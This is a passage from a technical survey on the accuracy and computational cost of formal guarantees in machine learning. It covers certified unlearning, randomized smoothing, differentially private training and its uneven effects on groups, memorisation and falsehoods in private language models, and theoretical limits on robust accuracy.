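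Knowing who is likely to request deletion can reduce the computation further. A company that operates in several countries could group the customers most likely to ask, so that their requests affect fewer shards. Grouping matters even more when deleting a whole category, which is the task in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). If the developer has spread the category at random, every shard contains some of it, so deleting it affects every shard.

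### Correcting a linear model

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, avoid retraining altogether for linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. Training such a model is like finding the lowest point of a bowl, where height stands for the training error at each setting of the weights. The error is convex, so the bowl has only one lowest point. Deleting a record changes the shape of the bowl a little and moves that point. A Newton step estimates the new position from the slope and curvature at the old one:

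w⁻ = w + H⁻¹Δ,

where w is the list of trained weights, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the bowl without the record.

In least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so one Newton step gives the same weights as retraining, and ε is 0. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes or a no, the step gives slightly different weights, and even a small difference can reveal that a record was removed. In an example from Guo and colleagues, each record has a feature that no other record has. Retraining without one of the records gives its feature a weight of exactly zero, so any other weight shows that the record was once in the training data.

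Noise hides this remaining error. The software adds it during the original training, by tilting the bowl in a random direction. After a deletion, an observer can't tell whether a small remaining slope comes from the deleted record or from the random tilt. For logistic regression, the remaining slope is at most

1 / (λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 100,000 records and λ = 0.01, this is about 0.1. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each component of the tilt then needs a standard deviation of about 0.49. The penalty gives the bowl a curvature of at least 1,000 in every direction, so the tilt typically shifts each weight by less than 0.0005.

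The accuracy loss in this example would be tiny, but it depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.001, the possible shift is a thousand times as large. A stronger penalty avoids this by keeping the weights small, but it can also reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data that is usually much tighter than the general formula.

Inverting H takes on the order of d³ operations for d weights. That is about a billion operations for a model with a thousand weights, which a laptop can manage. A model with a billion weights, the size of VaultGemma, would need about 10^27 operations, some 3,000 times as many as it took to train VaultGemma. The errors also add up over successive deletions, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

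*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, by Doikov and Koloskova (2026), shows that several Newton steps can do much better than one, because a few more steps greatly reduce the error that the noise has to hide. The number of steps needed depends mainly on the share of data removed and on how badly the original model predicts that data. Ordinary gradient steps also work, but the number needed grows with the size of the data. The method adds less noise in directions where the retained data varies a lot, because changes to the weights there affect more predictions. The paper has no experiments, but it implies that the accuracy penalty for linear models can be made very small with a modest amount of computation.

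### Why deep networks are harder

The training error of a deep network has many minima, so retraining without a record may end at a different one, which a step from the old weights can't predict. The training error can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions. H⁻¹ can then be arbitrarily large, and so can the bound on the step's error.

Zhang and colleagues handle this by capping the norm of the weight vector at a constant C, so any two permitted networks are at most 2C apart, and by adding a constant λ to the curvature, so that it is positive in every direction. They estimate the inverse of the curvature matrix from samples of the data. On handwritten digits, this was 470 times faster than calculating it exactly.

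The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test images and then on the 1,000 deleted images.

| | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.5 / 98.3 | 97.2 / 97.2 | 97.4 / 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 82.4 / 82.7 | 83.0 / 87.8 |
| SVHN | 93.3 / 94.5 | 93.3 / 93.1 | 92.9 / 93.7 |

Unlearning was more than ten times faster than retraining and reduced accuracy very little, but the proof is weak. Zhang and colleagues report ε from 100 to 5,000 and δ from 0.1 to 1. At ε = 100, the probability of a result can differ between unlearning and retraining by a factor of about 10^43, and δ = 1 guarantees nothing. They also chose by hand the constants that describe how smoothly the training error varies, because calculating valid ones was intractable.

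In the paper's own tests, this was far from a useful certificate. On CIFAR-10, C was 20, so any two permitted networks are at most 40 apart. The smallest error bound in the tests was 43.8, which is above 40 and so adds nothing to the limit the cap already gives. To reach ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 with that bound, the paper's formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 212 on every weight, but the experiment used 0.001.

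The unlearned CIFAR-10 network also classified the deleted images correctly almost as often as the original did, and about 5 percentage points more often than the retrained one. That suggests much of the deleted images' influence remained, perhaps because a large λ makes the Newton step very short. But an attack designed to detect deleted images was right 78.0% of the time on the unlearned network and 79.8% on the retrained one, so the attack gave no sign of extra leakage.

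### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a proof that needs no assumptions about the training error. In their main version, the software:

1. shrinks the original network's weights if their total length exceeds a limit;
2. calculates a gradient from retained data only, and clips it;
3. updates the weights, pulls them towards zero, and adds Gaussian noise;
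4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guarantee reaches its target;
5. fine-tunes on the retained data in the ordinary way, which can't weaken the guarantee because the deleted data plays no part.

This works because the run becomes hard to tell apart from a hypothetical second run that starts from a network trained without the deleted records. Step 1 limits how far apart the two runs can start, clipping limits how far they can drift apart later, and the noise gradually hides the remaining difference.

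Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with about 20,000 weights, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy. "Noise at once" means adding all the noise in one step and then fine-tuning.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise at once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
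| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The method saved 44% of the computation at 40% accuracy, but only 23% at 50% accuracy. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where large ordinary networks exceed 95%. The researchers accept that retraining may be better for a developer with enough computing power.

Another reason to doubt that the savings will grow is that the proof does not use the fact that the original and retrained networks are probably similar. It works for any two starting points within the limit on the weights, including an untrained network. So at ε = 1, if the method almost always reaches some accuracy from the trained network, it must reach that accuracy at least 37% of the time from an untrained one. The noisy phase therefore has to erase most of what the network knew, not just what it learned from the deleted images.

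In one published run, for example, the settings halved the existing weights at every step, so 30 steps shrank them about a billionfold, far below the level of the noise. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, then overtook that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues think the network had kept useful information, but this shrinkage suggests instead that the noise happened to provide a better starting point than the usual random weights.

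They also tested a larger system in which most of the network never saw private data. They froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small three-layer network on its output. On CIFAR-10, unlearning reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

Differential privacy did far worse on CIFAR-100, because its guarantee weakens with every extra record it must cover. According to *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026), a developer who uses it for unlearning must make training private enough to hide a change in as many records as users may delete. To cover 5,000 images at a total ε of 1, the ε for each image would have to be about 0.0002. Even with a total ε of 50, DP-SGD never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 passes in tests by Koloskova and colleagues.

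### Deletions that are not random

Most tests remove records at random, but real requests tend to cluster. For example, a new privacy law may prompt many people in one country to request removal at once, or users may withdraw one sensitive kind of photo. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) removed 8,000 images drawn mostly from a few categories. The retrained network then differs more from the original than it would after random removal, so a single Newton step approximates it less accurately.

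On CIFAR-10, the method from Zhang and colleagues reached 69.2% accuracy, 9.3 points below retraining. Guo and Cao's method takes several shorter Newton steps and checks after each one that its estimate of the training error was accurate. It reached 73.6%, 3.2 points below its own retrained network, but took 158 seconds instead of 48. On SVHN, the gap to retraining fell from 11.2 points to 4.1, but the computation again more than tripled. Guo and Cao report that their method is still faster than retraining, but they give no ε for any of these results, so the better accuracy could partly reflect weaker protection.

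If a company publishes a new version of its model after every deletion request, someone can compare the versions before and after and look for traces of the deleted record. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish a certificate for each published model from one for the whole sequence. They also distinguish companies that keep uncertified internal versions from those that keep only what they publish. They study high-dimensional models, in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of records. In their experiments, Newton-based updates tracked the target accurately and took much less computation than gradient updates, especially when the curvature differed greatly between directions.

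### Language models

The networks with the best certificates are tiny by current standards. VaultGemma has 50,000 times as many weights as the CIFAR-10 network that Koloskova and colleagues certified at ε = 1, and the largest Gemma 4 model has about 1.5 million times as many. If every weight received the same amount of noise, the noise vector would be about 220 times as long for VaultGemma as for the CIFAR-10 network. Koloskova and colleagues list this growth with model size as a limitation of their method.

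Formal guarantees exist for language models, but they cover less. VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee already covers the deletion of a single sequence at ε = 2, but for ten sequences the limit rises to ε = 20, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 485 million.

Developers can also freeze a language model and certify only a small added part. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, did this with a 3-billion-weight version of Llama. They trained a linear safety classifier with 3,073 weights on the model's internal activity. The classifier uses a form of least-squares regression, so a Newton step would be exact if computers did not round numbers.

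A deletion service stores running totals and subtracts each deleted record from them, but rounding errors make these totals drift slowly from the true totals for the remaining data. Software can then solve the stored equations perfectly and still get the wrong weights. In a stress test, a check against the stored equations approved nearly all the models that were too far from the result of true retraining. The method from Zhao and colleagues, which tracks the drift, approved none of them. For the Llama classifier, it certified all 21 versions tested in about a second each, compared with 2.6 seconds to build each proof from scratch. The number format also matters. In one test, no set of weights stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, could meet the required tolerance, while weights in another 16-bit format could.

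As with private fine-tuning, the guarantee does not cover what Llama learned in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a system may not have forgotten what a record meant, even if its classifier is close to a retrained one.

Adapters could extend exact unlearning to more useful systems. An adapter is a small set of new weights that changes the behaviour of a frozen model. A developer could train a separate adapter on each shard of private data and, when data must be removed, retrain only the adapter that used it, as in SISA. Guo and Cao cite 2024 work by Chowdhury and colleagues on exact unlearning with this kind of fine-tuning. Because the guarantee comes from retraining, it is exact however large the frozen model is, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. Each adapter also learns from less data, so accuracy could fall as it did with SISA.

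### Can a user check that the deletion happened?

A certificate describes what a procedure does when a company runs it. A user who asks for deletion also wants to know that the company ran it, which the final weights can't prove. If a model is just the average of 2, 4 and 6, its value is 4 with or without the middle record, so nobody who sees only the 4 can tell whether that record was deleted. Neural networks have the same problem because different datasets can lead to the same weights. A dishonest company could keep its old model and claim that it was trained without the record. Thudi and colleagues made this objection in 2022 and argued for defining unlearning by a procedure that others can audit.

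The usual approach is to check how the model was produced instead of checking its weights. Zhao and colleagues describe three methods from earlier research: auditing records of the training run, probing the released model for traces of the deleted data, and attaching a cryptographic proof that the prescribed computation was run. With a cryptographic proof, a company could first commit to a digital fingerprint of its dataset, then show that it produced the new model by the agreed procedure, without the deleted record. A user could check this without seeing the data or the weights.

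This answers the objection about the model, but it can't show that the company has no other copy of the record or no second model trained on it. Producing the proof also adds computation to a process meant to save computation. As Zhao and colleagues point out, proving that an update ran does not show that its rounded result is accurate enough, so a user would need proof of both.

### Has the penalty fallen?

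SVHN is the dataset that comes closest to giving a history of the penalty:

| | Deleted data | Guarantee | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourtoule and colleagues, 2019 | 18 requests | exact | under 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 random images | ε of 100 or more | 0.4 |
| The same method, tested by Guo and Cao, 2026 | skewed selection | no ε given | 11.2 |
| Guo and Cao, 2026 | skewed selection | no ε given | 4.1 |

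These figures do not show how the cost has changed over time. The 0.4-point and 11.2-point losses come from the same method, and the main difference between them is which images the researchers removed. The 2019 loss comes from splitting the data before anyone requested a deletion, while the later losses are measured against a retrained network. The strength of the proof also varies, from exact to unstated.

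The last two rows allow a fair comparison of accuracy. The 2026 method is more accurate than the 2024 one but uses more than three times the computation. Researchers would also have to hold ε and δ fixed to show that the penalty for certified deletion had fallen. The clearer change since 2019 is that useful certificates have spread from linear models to small neural networks, where certified deletion at ε = 1 has so far taken 6% to 50% less computation than retraining.

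## What costs does average accuracy leave out?

Average accuracy does not measure computation. Robustness certificates and private training usually need much more computation than ordinary models do, although certified deletion can reduce it. A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a large drop for a minority. Nor does accuracy measure how much protection the guarantee gives against a real attacker.

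### Computing a certificate

A smoothed classifier has to label many noisy copies of an image to certify one answer. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on faster certification, cites about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card for the 2019 method of Cohen and colleagues. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days. Certifying every picture from a car camera that takes ten a second would require about 1,100 such cards.

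Researchers have since cut the number of copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 per image, and some work uses 2,000. Using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that smoothing can prove. At 99.9% confidence, 2,000 unanimous votes support a radius of at most 2.7σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, which cuts the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold.

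A weaker guarantee can save more. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a quick check that might, for example, approve an answer if the network's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unaltered images. On ImageNet, at an l2 radius of 0.14, the results were:

| | Images certified, % | Network runs per image |
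|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1 | 2,000 |
| Quick check alone | 56.1 | 51 |
| Quick check, then smoothing if it fails | 72.4 | 829 |

Of the 51 runs, 50 choose the label and one certifies it. The guarantee is that, on average, an attacker can change the answer and still get it approved for at most 5% of future images. Those failures could all fall on one kind of image, such as stop signs. The 5% limit also depends on future images resembling the sample, so a check set up in summer might fail more often in snow.

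Proofs against small changes to every pixel can take even longer. Kaulen and colleagues gave their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it needed 1,311 hours to check the selected MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR ones. Each total covers several networks. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the totals by about 85%, to 208 and 227 hours, and didn't change the Pareto fronts.

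Certification takes computation when a model is used, as well as when it is tested. A certified accuracy of 64% is an average over test images, so it can't be used to determine whether the prediction for a particular road sign is certified. That requires a new proof for each image. Lipschitz networks avoid most of this computation because they need only one run per image.

### Computing private gradients

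Differential privacy adds computation during training but not when the model is used afterwards. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately, while ordinary training only needs the total for the batch. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) gives timings for one batch on an A100 chip. With DP-SGD, running the network took 102 milliseconds instead of 81, calculating the gradients took 681 instead of 164, and clipping added 27, so the private step took 3.3 times as long.

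Storing a separate gradient for each example also takes a lot of memory. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes 2 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so a hundred take 200 gigabytes. Software can instead compute only the length of each gradient, scale down the examples whose gradients are too long, and then calculate the total. *FlashDP* (2025) explains that this saves memory but repeats some of the computation.

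Even calculating gradient lengths takes a lot of memory for language models. One shortcut needs memory that grows with the square of the text's length, and another with the square of the network's width. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the lengths from random projections instead. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this saved up to 40% of the memory and halved the computation for the largest layer. The privacy proof has to allow for estimates that are too low and let overlong gradients through, but the noise it requires is close to the usual amount.

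Slow training also limits tuning, as it did for private models on ImageNet. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network to recognise animals and plants. Ordinary training took 8 hours and private training took about four days, so they completed a full private run with only one combination of settings.

### Who loses the accuracy?

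Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training hurts some groups much more than others. In one experiment, they reduced the number of handwritten eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. One trained privately, at ε = 6.2, recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. If eights make up a tenth of the test images and accuracy on every other digit falls by one percentage point, average accuracy falls by only about 3 points.

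A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, and their gradients were unusually long because the network had not yet learned to recognise them. Early in training without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for eights and less than 3 for common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 removed most of the signal from the eights. Accuracy on eights fell to 93% with clipping alone and to 77% with clipping and noise.

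Private models also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English, both of which were rare in the training data. But the private model still recognised reptiles well, even though they were fairly rare among the nature photographs. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also found mixed results. In one test, accuracy fell by 7 points for well-represented classes and 68 points for an under-represented one, but in census data the smaller group did not always lose more.

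*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) helps explain the exceptions. It proves a limit, for a simple network, on how much error privacy causes for a group. The limit rises as the group becomes rarer and as its distinguishing features become weaker compared with the noise, so a rare group with obvious features may lose little accuracy. The theory also predicts that privacy noise makes networks easier to fool with adversarial examples, so guaranteeing privacy may make robustness harder to guarantee.

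The groups that lose the most accuracy also tend to get the weakest privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest.

Pretraining on public data looks like the most promising remedy. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues privately fine-tuned a pretrained network on chest X-rays at ε = 8. Differences in AUC between groups defined by age, sex and race were, on average, no larger than in non-private models. Privacy lowered the overall AUC on CheXpert only from 90.0% to 89.2%, so there was little loss to divide among the groups. Xu and Chen warn that pretraining may help less when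 the public and private data have very different features.

The X-ray result also depends on the measure used. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested six datasets at ε = 5. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. It also widened the AUC gap on four, but not the same four. Equal AUC losses across groups therefore do not rule out unequal accuracy losses.

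Demelius and colleagues also tested two remedies. Choosing training settings for the private model raised overall accuracy on all six datasets, but it narrowed the accuracy gap on only three and eliminated the effect of privacy on one. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which shrinks all gradients by the same factor to preserve their relative sizes, narrowed the gap further on two. PATE, a different private method, trains many models on separate parts of the data and releases only their noisy votes. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that PATE affects groups less unequally than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels.

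*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that differential privacy protected every subgroup against attacks that try to identify training records, whichever fairness method was in use. But the accuracy loss varied with the method, the subgroup and the dataset, so a developer who adds a standard fairness method still has to measure the loss for each group.

### Private models and false statements

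Standard scores can also miss false statements by language models. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science, chosen because they were not in GPT-J's pretraining data. The model then wrote articles from the titles alone. A second language model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

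| | AI | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 |

Privacy lowered the scores by 2.5 to 6.1 points. The differences were statistically significant, except in one of the tests for AI articles at ε = 16. Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 AI topics. On the topics where both models had scored well, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

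Some of the false claims were consistent. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system for designing algorithms, both private models repeatedly described a video game. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, did not detect the problem, and the private models often scored better on it.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The private models did spread their probability more widely, but on topics from GPT-J's original pretraining, these models were about as accurate as the ordinary model. Spreading probability more widely therefore does not always produce more falsehoods.

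The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Private models scored slightly higher than a model that had never seen the new articles, so they seem to have learned a little from them, but much less than the ordinary model did. They kept between 18% and 47% of the improvement, by the measure used earlier. The task also required a full article on every topic, so a model that had learned little had to make up the rest. Training a model to flag what it hasn't learned might reduce the harm, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test this.

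The experiment does not isolate the effect of privacy either. The ordinary model trained on batches of 8 and the private ones on batches of 4,096. After accounting for the number of passes over the data, the ordinary model received about 380 times as many updates. The ordinary and private models also scaled their added weights differently. A run with the private settings but no clipping or noise would show how much of the gap comes from privacy.

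Ramesh and colleagues found larger gaps for VaultGemma, whose pretraining was also private. It scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science ones, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On science, it did no better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released before the articles existed. However, there is no non-private model of the same size trained on the same data to compare it with. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on different data, while Gemma 2 2B shares the data but is about twice as large. VaultGemma trailed both, which makes it less likely that size or data alone explains the gap.

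### Why a private model can still recite its training data

VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences, so it gives weaker protection to text that appears in many of them. If a thousand sequences contain the same software licence, removing one leaves 999 copies, and the model would learn the licence with or without it. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model can reproduce the licence word for word.

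Google tested about a million random passages from the training data and found that VaultGemma could complete none of them. Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated passages instead in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026). They took 15,000 passages of 100 tokens that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, and kept 14,460 after filtering. They gave the model the first half of each passage and compared its continuation with the second half. The table shows the percentage of passages recalled.

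| | Exact | At most 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 |

The paper's summary puts the approximate figure for VaultGemma at 12.6%. With five attempts per passage, exact recall rose to 9.8%. One passage was a string of random-looking characters, which the model could hardly have completed by guessing.

Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the proof, because they chose text that probably appears in many sequences. They could not count the copies in VaultGemma's training data. Privacy may account for only part of the 30% reduction compared with Gemma 2 2B, since larger models tend to memorise more.

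Researchers sent VaultGemma 200 simple prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone called Mark. Two answers contained details of real people that the researchers could confirm online. Without the training data, they could not tell whether the model had memorised those details. But a public official's contact details may appear on many pages, in which case a guarantee for single sequences protects them very little. Removing duplicate text before training would bring the guarantee closer to what people expect from it.

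### Do the standard settings match real threats?

The radii usually used for image guarantees are small compared with the changes many physical attacks make. Suppose a sticker covers 1% of a 224-by-224 colour photograph and changes each value there by half its range. The change has an l2 size of about 19, nearly 40 times the radius of 0.5 at which researchers often report results. It also exceeds an l-infinity radius of 8/255, because it changes each covered value by about 127/255.

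Small radii fit an attacker who can edit a digital file but must keep the change invisible, such as when a doctor will also look at a medical scan. They fit less well when nobody else checks the image. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it or write across it.

Berrada and colleagues say that typical privacy budgets (ε) lie between 1 and 10. They calculate that at ε = 8, an attacker cannot reliably tell whose record was in the training data unless other information has narrowed the choice to fewer than 18 people. This is useful protection against a stranger, but less useful against a colleague who has already narrowed the choice to three patients.

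A weak guarantee may still stop practical attacks, because the proof assumes an attacker who knows far more than most do. Training JetBrains' code model at ε = 30, for example, made its training examples much harder to identify. In a more extreme example, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 1,311, facts had to appear at least 7 times per pass, or 30 according to another passage in the paper. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when they appeared 60 times per pass.

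ε = 1,311 is meaningless as a formal limit because it allows probabilities to change by a factor with 570 digits. Yet the noise stopped the model learning a fact that appeared only once per pass. This defence is empirical, so a better attack might defeat it. An attacker may also be able to tell whether a record was in the data without making the model recite it.

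## How far can the cost fall?

An accuracy penalty can come from the task, from too little data or too small a model, or from a proof method that fails to certify safe models. Better proof methods, more data and larger models can shrink the penalty until only the part due to the task remains.

### A task that forces a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classification task in which robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. Every input belongs to class +1 or −1 and consists of one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly to the correct class's side of zero.

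With 10,000 weak features, centres at 0.03 or −0.03 are enough for the average of all the features to identify the class 99.9% of the time, even though one weak feature is almost useless on its own. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move each centre to the opposite side, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

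No classifier can score much better on both counts. After the attack, an input from class +1 with a strong feature of +1 looks just like an unaltered input from class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common (95% against 5%), so each point of clean accuracy that a developer gives up can add at most 19 points under attack:

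accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × (1 − clean accuracy).

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The bound holds even if the exact distribution of the data is known, so neither more data nor a larger network would help. In this task, robustness permanently lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points.

### Do real images overlap?

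In the invented task, any input could come from either class, because a bell curve never reaches zero. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes of real images overlap in the same way. For each training image in four collections, they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value. If the smallest of these distances is more than twice the certified radius, the balls around images from different classes do not touch.

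| | Usual test radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet, selected categories | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any attack smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attack smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still picks the right class.

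On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is about 27/255. That is more than 8/255, so overlap between the classes does not explain why certified accuracy at that radius has stalled near 36%.

But the measurement covers only images in the collections, and new images could lie closer together. The SVHN figure also leaves out three images, including a photograph that appears twice with different labels. No classifier, robust or not, can get both copies right. Building the perfect classifier would also require knowledge of every possible image in each class, which nobody has.

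Prach and Lampert used their task, in which a robust classifier has to learn an arbitrary table, to show how much that missing knowledge can matter. With inputs of just 23 numbers, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, so no learning method averages even 51% robust accuracy across all such tables.

They also proved that enough data always solves the problem if inputs are bounded and a classifier exists that tolerates changes of size m to every number. A sufficient amount for robustness at half that radius is

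37 × ⌈1/m⌉^d,

where d is the number of values in each input and the brackets mean rounding up. For CIFAR-10 images and m = 16/255, the result has about 3,700 digits. Real photographs are much more regular than arbitrary tables of numbers, so they should need far less. But the experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that learning is the obstacle. Networks trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that gap for two training methods.

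### The law of robustness

A network can also be too small to be both accurate and robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more weights than merely fitting it. Suppose a model with p weights learns from n examples, each made of d numbers. If it fits the training labels more closely than their random noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

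L ≳ √(nd/p),

where ≳ means "at least, up to constants and logarithmic factors". With 50,000 examples of 100 numbers each, 50,000 weights may be enough to fit the labels, but L is then at least about 10. Bringing L down to about 1 takes 5 million weights.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that a function that changes slowly is close to its average almost everywhere. A given function of this kind fits n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights of limited size can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. Rearranging this gives the law.

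Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an earlier experiment on handwritten digits. They estimated that a robust network would need between 1 million and 10 million weights. In the experiment, accuracy under attack jumped at about 200,000 weights and was still improving at 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke speculated that good robust models for ImageNet need at least 10 billion to 100 billion weights, which would make LipNeXt, at 2 billion, 5 to 50 times too small. But they assumed 14 million photographs, and the thousand-category version of ImageNet used for certified networks has only 1.28 million. Their estimate also depends on the effective dimension of photographs, which is lower than the number of pixel values because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. They assumed a dimension in the thousands but also cite an estimate of about 40. With 1.28 million photographs and 40 dimensions,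 their law requires only about 50 million weights, so LipNeXt's low accuracy may have little to do with its size.

Having enough weights does not guarantee robustness, and a developer can avoid the law by stopping training before the model fits the noise. The law also covers only certain kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, November 2026) extended it to data in which extreme values are more common. The same formula holds as long as the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that, the bound weakens, and a small L requires about n√d weights instead of nd. With 10,000 numbers per input, that is 100 weights per example instead of 10,000. Peter proved that some data do permit this smaller number of weights, but only for models whose complexity is more than 268 million times the number of examples.

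*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) makes no such assumption about the data. It gives a lower limit on L that adding weights cannot remove. The limit grows with the amount of data, on the order of n^(1/d), so it is weak in high dimensions. For 14 million images with an effective dimension of 40, it is about 1.5, and a thousand times more data would raise it only to about 1.8.

All these results concern the fit to the training data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, linked them to performance on new data, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke had called a "fantastic open problem". If v is the noise in the labels and e is the model's training error, both measured as squared errors, then its error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

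v − (√e + L·r)².

With v = 0.25, e = 0.04 and L·r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. It arises because a model can memorise noisy training labels but cannot predict the noise in new ones. Cleaner labels would reduce this gap, but more weights would not close it.

### Networks that are robust but hard to certify

Some limits disappear when a developer changes the proof method. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev studied a row of points two units apart with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly, but interval proofs at a radius of α fail for every such network once the row has at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. At a radius of 0.5, which is half the distance from a point to the midpoint between it and its neighbour, the proofs fail for rows of nine or more points.

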